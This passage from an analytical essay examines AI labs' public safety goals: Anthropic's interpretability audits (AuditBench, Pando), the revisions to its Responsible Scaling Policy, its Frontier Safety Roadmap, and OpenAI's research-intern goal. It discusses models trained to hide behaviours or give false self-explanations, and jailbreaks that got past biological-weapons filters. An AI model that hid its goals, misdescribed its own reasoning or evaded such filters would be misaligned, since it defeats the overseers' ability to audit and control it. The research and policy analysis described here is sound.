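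Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, with some exceptions. In one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 by revealing features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask the right questions. With two of the prompting tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. In another model, the autoencoder revealed features related to programming tests, which were directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the agent didn't work out what they meant.

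The scores also don't measure false alarms. The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any one was right, so nine wrong guesses didn't lower its score. In the example with 63 flags, however, staff would have to investigate every one.

Such comparisons don't show the value of looking inside a model if the tool helps an auditor find something the model would have revealed to a good questioner anyway. In a second test, *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled what models said about themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a rule for buying a car might depend on one to four of the ten facts in a description. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule.

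An AI agent saw ten decisions from each model, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and tried to predict further decisions. When the model's explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

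Zhong and colleagues also proved that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information its output gives about the decision beyond what the examples and explanation already provide. Most of the tools seem to have provided little such information. Their output mainly reflected which facts were in the description, and only the tools that measured each fact's effect tracked which facts had decided the answer.

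These results count against the methods that had made Amodei optimistic, but they may understate what Anthropic can do. Both tests used ready-made autoencoders on openly available models, some of them very small. In the original experiment, Anthropic trained its autoencoder on the flawed model itself. More capable agents might also make better use of the same clues.

Results also vary with the planted flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with hidden medical biases. Three interpretability tools helped an auditor find biases about race, but one of them made biases about age harder to find. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), nobody knows whether a tool that finds planted flaws will do as well with flaws that arise naturally, the kind Anthropic's goal concerns.

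AuditBench had five authors who worked at Anthropic and others who were in its fellowship programme. The company's goal evidently did not stop them from publishing evidence against its favoured tools. This counts against the most worrying kind of lock-in, where a lab hides bad results to protect an announcement.

The wording of the goal could still distort Anthropic's choices. If clever prompting finds most problems, the company has achieved what matters for safety, but it has not shown that "interpretability" can detect them. A goal to detect most problems by any method would have avoided this. Anthropic can switch to other kinds of interpretability without changing the goal. In AuditBench, for example, one of the two strongest tools for looking inside a model was an AI system that describes another model's internal activity in words.

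## How Anthropic's scaling policy directed safety work, and why it was rewritten in 2026

Anthropic attached no penalty to missing its interpretability goal, but its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was much stricter as written. In September 2023, the company promised to stop making its models more capable whenever its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and the person who led the rewrite of the policy published a long account of how it had directed the company's safety work.

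### Safety levels and the promise to pause

In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but added little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic attack or passed at least half of a set of tasks testing the skills it would need to survive and copy itself without human help.

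Anthropic promised different safeguards for training a model and for releasing it. Before training an ASL-3 model, it would secure the model's weights so that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them, and so that even governments could do so only at significant expense. It would release the model only after leading experts had tried and failed to get the model to help them cause a catastrophe. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

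The company also wanted a margin for error. It would test a model each time its effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better techniques) had grown fourfold, and the tests would trigger at about a sixth of the level that worried the company. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests would trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 would continue training, but its next test, at 396, would trigger a pause well before 600.

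Anthropic's board could amend the policy, and the first version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. GovAI notes that the second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the wider exception was in a footnote, while *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, had called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

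### Safeguards that Anthropic still had to invent

The RSP also committed Anthropic to research, because some of the safeguards it required did not yet exist. Anthropic wrote that complying with the higher levels might take "research or technical breakthroughs". It guessed that ASL-4 would require new security techniques, several years of planning, and enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and model testing to make a positive case that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures.

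The RSP's deadline for the research depended on how capable Anthropic's models became, so the faster the company improved them, the sooner it would need the research. Unlike OpenAI's superalignment pledge, the policy set no date and no amount of compute.

Anthropic had promised to test its models at least every three months. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this forced teams to run frequent tests when they could have been making the tests more thorough and improving their methods. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could reliably predict how much further a model could grow before it became dangerous. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic admitted that its latest tests had been three days late and that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one area to establish the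 margin.

Anthropic therefore spent 13 months under a schedule that made its testing worse, then changed the schedule and explained why. This was a mild case of lock-in, and it was probably easy to end because few people outside the company had strong feelings about testing intervals.

### Karnofsky's account

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea behind policies like the RSP. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives his view of how the policy affected the company's work. It is the most direct insider account of how a public commitment affected research at a frontier lab.

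He is not neutral, because he led the rewrite he was defending and has a financial interest in Anthropic's success through his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The achievements and failures he describes also support his argument, since the achievements show public goals can work and the failures show Anthropic needed different ones. His doubts about whether the achievements were worthwhile are more persuasive, because they do little to help his case.

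#### Filters against misuse

Karnofsky's main example of success is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic needed them because users can often find a "jailbreak", a phrasing that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the filters largely because the RSP put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks.

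Once the filters had been invented, engineers still had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure companies offering Claude on their own platforms used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Because the RSP set the goal, a senior official responsible for the policy could take part in all these decisions and meet regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky believes that without something like the RSP, some teams would have made the effort, others would not have, and the protection would have been weak.

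He is "pretty uncertain" whether it was worth all the energy. In a footnote, he concedes that the researchers might have used their time better, though he generally favours projects with useful results and this one was fairly quick.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, questioned whether the filters achieved much. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model in about ten hours, which would hardly delay someone serious about building a biological weapon. Other commenters pointed out that his main example concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had excluded from its claims. A researcher who had since found a way past the biological filters said it took about 40 hours of work and that Anthropic then fixed the flaw. Habryka accepted that he might be wrong. The filters seem to make an attack harder, but the same researchers might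 have reduced risk more by doing something else.

#### Security

The RSP also concentrated security work on preventing the theft of model weights. Much of this effort went into limiting how quickly data could leave Anthropic's systems. Model weights are very large files, so slowing their transfer leaves more time to catch a thief. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, for example, stealing 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take at least 100 days.

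Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected the many small, "unsexy" security improvements that would protect it against a wide range of attacks. He accepts some of the blame because he emphasised model weights in the past.

Staff also disagreed about what the policy required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even its own skilled employees from stealing weights they were authorised to use, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the policy did not require protection against such insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would probably have met this easier standard without the limits on outgoing data, its most prominent security project. On that reading, the project went beyond what the policy required, while other work that might have mattered more had to wait.

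On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. It explained in its changelog that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was a jailbreak available to many users. The explanation is plausible, but changing the standard so soon before the release allowed Anthropic to comply by lowering the requirement.

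It is unclear how much of Anthropic's work the RSP directed. Habryka first suggested that most of the company's safety efforts in 2024 and 2025 revolved around the policy. Karnofsky replied that it had provided "an organizing framework" for a lot of work that would have made sense anyway. Habryka, an outsider, then lowered his guess to 15–20% of the work at Anthropic. Both think the policy affected a substantial amount of work, but that much of the company's safety research had other causes.

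#### The next level

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and then had to prepare for the next level, which most people understood to mean protecting model weights from hackers working for governments. Karnofsky reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it to similar effect. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security it described.

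Karnofsky says urgency disappeared under the threat of a pause, which might have been expected to produce a frantic research effort. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of money and effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement did not apply soon. A commitment to research that nobody thinks will succeed in time may therefore have little effect on what researchers do.

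The scaling policy affected how Anthropic judged its models. Because reaching the next level could have meant a pause, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but outsiders cannot easily check this because the evidence was often ambiguous. For example, Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

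The same difficulty arose with AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and the judgment was "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and removed the threshold.

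### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky concludes from these experiences that a company should set public goals that are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A robustly beneficial goal will still look like a good use of effort if circumstances change. Resisting jailbreaks was ambitious and proved achievable. The security standard was achievable but not very ambitious if it left out insiders, and unachievable if it included them. The requirements of the next level were far out of reach. He compares this to running, where someone trying to beat their own best five-kilometre time will probably run faster than someone trying to break the world record.

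Anthropic had chosen its original goals by asking what would make the risk low. Karnofsky admits he supported this approach in 2023. He assumed that companies would object to anything they could not do, and that someone would "figure something out" if AI advanced quickly and governments did not act. He already thought a company could not protect its model weights from governments if powerful AI arrived very soon.

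His rule is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. Nobody knew in 2023 that the filters would work, and he is still unsure that they were the best use of the researchers' time, so even his best example may fail the third test. A company that wants only achievable goals may also choose ones it would have reached anyway. Under the old method, outsiders could at least see how much protection Anthropic thought was necessary, even if the company could not provide it.

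Karnofsky thinks staff worked toward the RSP's goals because everyone knew that Anthropic had publicly declared them and that its leaders supported them, so anyone who endangered them would meet resistance. He does not think the possibility of a pause was the main motivation. He expects that embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews can still provide much of this pressure for goals with no such threat behind them. If he is right, the reputational harm from failure occurs largely inside the company and may persist even when journalists take no notice.

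### The promise to define the next level

Before the rewrite, Anthropic had dropped one part of the original policy, a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model and to develop tests to warn it when a model was getting close to ASL-4. That way, it would always know the next stopping point before passing the current one. The promise set no standard for how demanding the definition had to be.

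In March 2025 Anthropic replaced its commitment to define each safety level in advance with a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. According to Anthropic's changelog, dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, so defining them in advance would have made the policy needlessly complicated. Two months later, the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. By then it had described some more dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to a state's weapons programme, but it had not published the detailed warning tests for them.

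Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning one of its earliest promises. The company answered that it had followed its formal process for changing the policy, including board approval. But its page of policy updates had called the March changes "minor" and mentioned only the new promise. A reader had to check the detailed record of changes to learn that Anthropic had removed the old one.

This change falls somewhere between an openly revised commitment and a silently dropped one. It attracted far less attention than the end of the pause promise a year later, although both changes removed something that could have slowed Anthropic down. How much a revision damages a lab's reputation evidently depends heavily on how prominent the original promise was and how easily people can find the change.

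### How long the rewrite took

Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, and Anthropic published it on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, recalled discussions of something like the new policy, open to much of the staff, as early as January 2025. The change took 12 or 13 months from the first known proposals.

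Some of that year went to the routine work of changing a policy, which might take nearly as long for an ordinary company document. Staff had to write the new policy, consult colleagues and get the board's approval. They also prepared the first Risk Report and Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's new list of safety goals. Thomas said many employees had been able to read near-final drafts for at least three months.

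Karnofsky nevertheless wanted the change to happen "a lot faster", and said the old policy had been distorting the company's work every day. He also complained that many people treated the RSP as a "sacred cow" and thought it dishonourable to make it less binding, though he did not say this attitude caused the delay. If it did, the delay was a case of lock-in, because fear of how a change would look led the company to keep a policy that its own specialist thought harmful.

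The delay could have been longer than a year. Habryka says he had repeatedly warned Anthropic employees that they could not protect their models from government hackers, and that almost all of them dismissed him. If the requirement was unrealistic from the beginning, Anthropic kept it for about two and a half years. But people who think the old policy was better would not count any of that time as delay.

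Karnofsky wants revisions to meet some resistance, though less than this one did. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, which would make it hard to change "good policies for bad reasons" without making every policy hard to change. He also says he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how people would react to later changes. If other executives reason the same way, severe criticism of revisions will lead companies to promise less in the first place.

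### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that no company can keep AI safe by itself. It reasoned that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The new policy therefore separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

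| Subject | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic would pause | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from governments | Expected at the next level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI able to do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic would make a case that it had dealt with the risks | Threshold removed |
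| Risk assessment | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | Regular Risk Reports, including some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic also kept an official to oversee the policy, the board's power to approve changes, and a channel for employees to report violations anonymously. In April 2026, it added a sentence saying it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, and the company was revising it much more often than before.

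The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its models in two situations, both involving AI that could compress two years of progress into one. If Anthropic is about to build such a model and clearly no rival is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If all its rivals with such models can make that argument for theirs, Anthropic will wait until it can do the same. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Karnofsky describes these commitments mainly as a signal of the company's intentions.

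GovAI points out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals are careful or far behind. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, the company therefore keeps the weaker safeguards, whereas before it would have kept the strict ones.

### Who relied on the promise

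Critics argue that Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a promise it then withdrew. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. He cites an exchange in which someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

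After the rewrite, Hubinger said that he had been describing the policy as it stood, not promising that it would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that tells users it has committed never to share their private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The comparison is unkind, but it shows why people who ask about a commitment want to know what a company will do, not just what its current policy is.

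Another commenter said people had chosen careers because of the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that Anthropic had used the promise to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Thomas agreed that the RSP had helped somewhat with recruitment. He also said that many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they should have, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement".

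Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he was surprised by how few specific examples critics gave of who had promised what, and of who had made important decisions because of it. There is indeed little public evidence of harm, but the promise is documented. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. By then, Karnofsky had been arguing for a different policy for about three months, and outsiders could rely for most of a year on a promise that the company's own specialist wanted to remove.

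### Whether it was ever a commitment

Mowshowitz argues that a company whose promise depends on what its rivals do should say so prominently from the beginning. Doing so would have given Anthropic's rivals a reason to join and spared Anthropic the accusation of bad faith. He also thinks the new policy will encourage other labs to treat a race as inevitable.

Anthropic's promise to pause gives rivals a reason to slow down only if they believe Anthropic will keep it when pausing is expensive, even if they speed up. Leaders making threats face the same problem in Fearon's model. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he could recall only one exception to the rule that AI companies promise to do something safe and expensive later, then "renege as soon as the bill comes due".

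Karnofsky answers that he never expected the RSP to produce a voluntary pause. He wanted it to push companies to improve their safeguards, provide a model for laws and help people agree about the risks. METR's original description of such policies, which he helped develop, suggested an exception for cases where careless companies were racing ahead. He also believes some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky has been consistent about this, but says other Anthropic employees told him something very different.

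Most of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise regardless of the consequences. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz thought it better to announce the change early than to break the promise just before releasing a dangerous model. They still thought the company should be held accountable for having made it. Mowshowitz thought only public anger enforced the commitment, so Karnofsky could not reasonably cite that anger as a reason not to make commitments.

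Both sides have a point, because anger over revisions can deter good ones as well as bad ones. Karnofsky wants the backlash against a change to depend on whether the new policy is better. Snyder and Borghard found that the public often judges leaders' threats this way, but changes to the RSP are harder to judge because much of the evidence is inside Anthropic and experts disagree about the rest. Some penalty for any broken promise is a crude protection against a company that can always find a good reason to break one.

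### Whether flexibility invites motivated reasoning

A LessWrong user called aysja objected that Anthropic had chosen the wrong remedy for the pressure on its risk assessments. If staff felt pressure to understate the danger because a pause would hurt the company, she argued, then Anthropic could not safely govern itself. Removing the requirement to pause made it easier for staff to be honest, but also left the company free to release a dangerous model. She thought poor evidence and an unfavourable political climate called for more caution rather than less.

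Karnofsky replied that he meant a psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. He thinks Anthropic will find it easier to write candid Risk Reports if a worrying conclusion does not automatically stop its work. He admits that flexible policies would leave other companies free to publish empty reports, but he hopes outsiders will compare the reports and shame the companies whose work is poor.

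In comments to TIME that Mowshowitz quotes, Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports and safety goals. He took the change as a sign that Anthropic had to go into "triage mode" because its methods for assessing and reducing risk could not keep up with its models. But he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold, even a badly chosen one, provides such a moment.

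GovAI's researchers began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still expected the change to make the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and they feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Anthropic would also continue to set its own goals and judge its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

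They thought the company could have promised more without depending on its rivals. For example, it could have committed to a minimum level of staff or spending for its new safety goals. Anthropic could then still have changed a research method when the evidence turned against it, but it would have been harder to move the people and money away from safety.

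## Dated goals with a public record of changes, 2025 to 2026

When Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, it began publishing a list of safety goals with target dates. The list, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and Anthropic records every change to it. OpenAI had announced two dated goals for AI systems that do AI research in October 2025, but it kept no comparable record. Both companies judged for themselves whether they had met their goals.

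### How the Roadmap works

Each goal on the Roadmap has a target date, and Anthropic often states how confident it is of success. When the company finishes or changes a goal, it adds a dated entry to a log and moves the old text to an archive, *Previous goals*. Readers can therefore compare what Anthropic first said it would do with what it later reported. The public version leaves out some details to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees and the board can read the whole document.

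Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the company's dated goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". But the company does commit to keeping a Roadmap and to discussing any changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but does not have to judge whether the goals were good or whether a change was wise.

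Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". This fits Karnofsky's view that public goals should be ambitious but achievable. The company can still lower a goal because its priorities have changed, and that exception is hard to police. Teams usually miss deadlines because other work took up their time, and a manager can honestly describe this as either a failure to deliver or a choice of priorities.

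Jiang and colleagues found that many climate targets disappeared without an announcement. The archive addresses that problem. If Anthropic dropped a goal without explanation, anyone could still find the old text and its date.

### What happened to the first goals

The Roadmap began with eight goals in February 2026. By 19 October, five were no longer on the page, including the one to launch "moonshots", ambitious security projects that might well fail. Anthropic had launched two moonshots and set separate goals for them.

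| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic recorded | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three security moonshots | 1 April 2026 | Started two | Kept |
| Write a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March | Kept |
| Propose rules for the AI industry | 1 July 2026 | Judged it met on 8 July | Kept, possibly a week late |
| Moonshot: plan an extremely secure workplace | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" | Openly revised, then kept |
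| Moonshot: verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built a prototype | Kept |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Did part of it, retired it on 19 October | Openly revised, after the deadline |
| Find jailbreaks better than outsiders can | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 | Kept, early |

The other three goals were not yet due. Anthropic wanted to investigate cyber attacks automatically and to monitor all its important AI development by 1 January 2027, and to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027.

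Anthropic's clearest success was in red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The company already ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks. In February, it set out to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks that got past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the bounty's participants together. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed, because this was a research problem.

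It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from its bounties, against three generations of its biological weapons filters. In the 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

This was a slightly easier test than the goal implied. Anthropic compared its system with the best submission for each question, but several weaker submissions might together have exposed more kinds of weakness. It also reported results only for biological weapons. But the company had chosen its bounty as the comparison eight months earlier, so it could not pick an easier one after seeing the results. The goal also did not specify a method, so the researchers could drop any approach that failed.

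The data-retention goal ended less clearly. Anthropic promises many customers that it will not store their conversations, which makes misuse harder to detect. In its short description of the goal, the company said it would analyse the problem and use the analysis to set new goals. The details also allowed it to announce that it would set none, which it did on 5 May. It said that it had already begun a major project on data retention for some future models, and that a public date would not add useful pressure.

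Outsiders could not check this explanation in May, but some evidence appeared later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "data retention issues" with the Claude Fable model among the reasons for a difficult period in Anthropic's business that summer. The project seems to have gone ahead at some commercial cost, without a public deadline.

### The security moonshots

In April, Anthropic set goals for its two moonshots. One was to explore what its work would be like under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. It planned to list the necessary components and make a first estimate of costs and timelines by 15 May. The other was to build a prototype by 30 September that could prove which model had produced a given output. Such a check might reveal whether someone had secretly altered or replaced a model.

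On 5 May, Anthropic moved the May deadline to 30 September because it wanted the same people to work on its long list of ordinary security improvements. Karnofsky had worried that the company was neglecting this kind of work. Anthropic added that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but that it would finish the study anyway.

Anthropic announced the change ten days before the May deadline, said where the effort would go, and set a new date. Keeping the original date might have looked better, but it would have delayed more useful work.

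In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had made the list and built trial environments to measure how much extreme security would slow people down, but had not focused on physical controls. The dated promise covered only the list and the estimates, so the trial environments went beyond it. A critic could still call Anthropic's assessment generous, because the company had described physical controls as part of the project. By October, Anthropic also planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. It might not have got that far if it had abandoned the study when it became sceptical in May.

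The log also helped to clear up a mistake. Anthropic's May version of the page gave two target dates for the moonshots, 15 and 30 September. In July the company removed the earlier date, calling it a typing error. The log entry from 5 May had already given 30 September as the new date for the delayed study, which suggests that the July change was not a quiet extension.

### The retired alignment goal

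Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public description of the character and principles it wants its models to have. The company's only dated alignment goal, which had several parts, was to be training and testing its models in line with this document by 1 October.

- Anthropic would keep the public Constitution up to date.
- It would check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the Constitution.
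- It would assess the alignment of its models, using interpretability as well as tests of behaviour.
- It would thoroughly test these assessments, probably by trying them on deliberately misaligned models.

Anthropic softened the first part in July. It had promised to update the public document within 90 days of relevant internal changes, but the new deadline was 90 days after deploying a model trained on the changed version. If the company changed the Constitution on 1 January and deployed a model trained on it on 1 April, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 June. If it never deployed such a model, there would be no deadline. Anthropic described the change as clarifying the language, but it published the old and new wording together.

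The company retired the whole goal on 19 October, 18 days after it was due. It said it had kept the Constitution up to date and had tested its assessments on misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also run the training-data check. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample found nothing either.

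Finding no problems is a sensible reason to stop, but how strong a reason depends on how good the check was. If a reviewer who would notice every problem finds none in 1,000 training examples, probably fewer than about 0.3% of all examples are faulty. If the reviewer notices only one problem in ten, the share could be as high as 3%. The check was meant to find conflicts that Claude could detect, so it could have missed any that Claude failed to recognise. Anthropic could have measured the share of problems the check caught by planting faulty examples in the sample, but it did not report doing so.

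The interpretability part is harder to judge. Anthropic had said it would aim for interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". In October, it reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and featured in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It did not say whether interpretability had revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed, and AuditBench had shown that finding such things could be difficult.

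Anthropic said it would consider which goals were most effective for alignment and publish more later. Until then, the Roadmap has no dated alignment goal, although the scaling policy describes it as containing concrete plans for alignment. The Roadmap page still lists regular alignment audits among the measures Anthropic expects to have in place by the time AI can automate large research teams. Anthropic thinks AI could reach that point as soon as early 2027.

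### Telling a revision from a retreat

Delaying the moonshot was probably a real change of priorities, because Anthropic announced the delay before the deadline, explained which work would benefit, and reported results by the new date. It is much less clear whether retiring the alignment goal was also a real change of priorities. Anthropic retired it after the deadline without replacing it, and the most important evidence was in training data that outsiders cannot see.

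Anthropic may have retired the goal because the training-data check really was a waste of time, because it needed staff elsewhere, or because it preferred not to record a failure. The last explanation seems less likely because Anthropic volunteered that its tests had been less extensive than planned. But that admission also shows that it had not met the goal in full, and a useless data check is no reason to stop pursuing the other parts.

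The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic published its plans to sell shares to the public a week later. But it could be innocent, because the alignment and moonshot goals had come due within the previous three weeks and the company had to report on them anyway.

The Roadmap seems to have caused little lock-in. Anthropic stopped a check that was finding nothing, delayed a speculative project for more practical work, and declined to set a goal it thought unnecessary. There was no visible public outcry to deter it. A Roadmap this easy to change may also do little to stop Anthropic from abandoning useful work. The Roadmap might protect alignment research better if Anthropic had to keep at least one dated goal in each area but could change which goal that was.

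Some of the new goals are even more flexible. Anthropic promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on giving outside evaluators deeper access to AI companies. It also promised that by 15 January 2027 it would either publish a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it had decided not to.

### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

OpenAI's two goals were mainly about making AI more capable. In October 2025, Altman said the company was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It planned to run them on hundreds of thousands of AI chips. "We may totally fail at this goal," he added in a post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* also quotes him saying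 that OpenAI would "define what that means" for the 2028 researcher.

OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on alignment. Its superalignment team planned such a system in 2023 specifically for alignment, whereas the new goal covers AI research of all kinds.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It did not mention the number of chips.

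Much of its evidence concerned how heavily researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked in OpenAI's research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever and asking for less help on an internal support channel. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

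Success at real tasks is better evidence. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose from January to July. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful cases. OpenAI did not say what success rate would count as reaching the goal.

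The agents' frequent need for help is consistent with the announcement, because an intern needs supervision and OpenAI's definition allows for it. But the announcement depended heavily on that definition. OpenAI could not have announced success on these figures if it had required agents to complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and it might have met the goal months earlier if it had required only that they sometimes complete a long task with help.

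OpenAI "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade", as Gear Live put it in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026). A company in this position will be tempted to choose a test it can pass, because missing a well-known goal would be embarrassing and few people will look closely at the definition of success. This can happen without anyone lying, since "research intern" has no standard meaning and the people choosing between reasonable definitions have usually seen the results.

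Anthropic also graded itself, but its red-teaming goal was harder to reinterpret because it had chosen the comparison in advance and outsiders had supplied the submissions to beat. OpenAI could similarly publish a set of research tasks and a pass mark in advance for the 2028 goal. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing how often people had to step in, because readers can use that figure to apply a stricter standard than the company's own.

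OpenAI has also described the 2028 goal in different ways. In a 2026 blog post, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that by March 2028 "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research might be done by AI systems working "in tandem" with people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treats this as a retreat from full automation and says it is unclear whether the reasons were technical or social. In September, OpenAI again wrote of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, this time one that "can work under human supervision". A log like Anthropic's would have given OpenAI a place to explain whether it had changed the goal.

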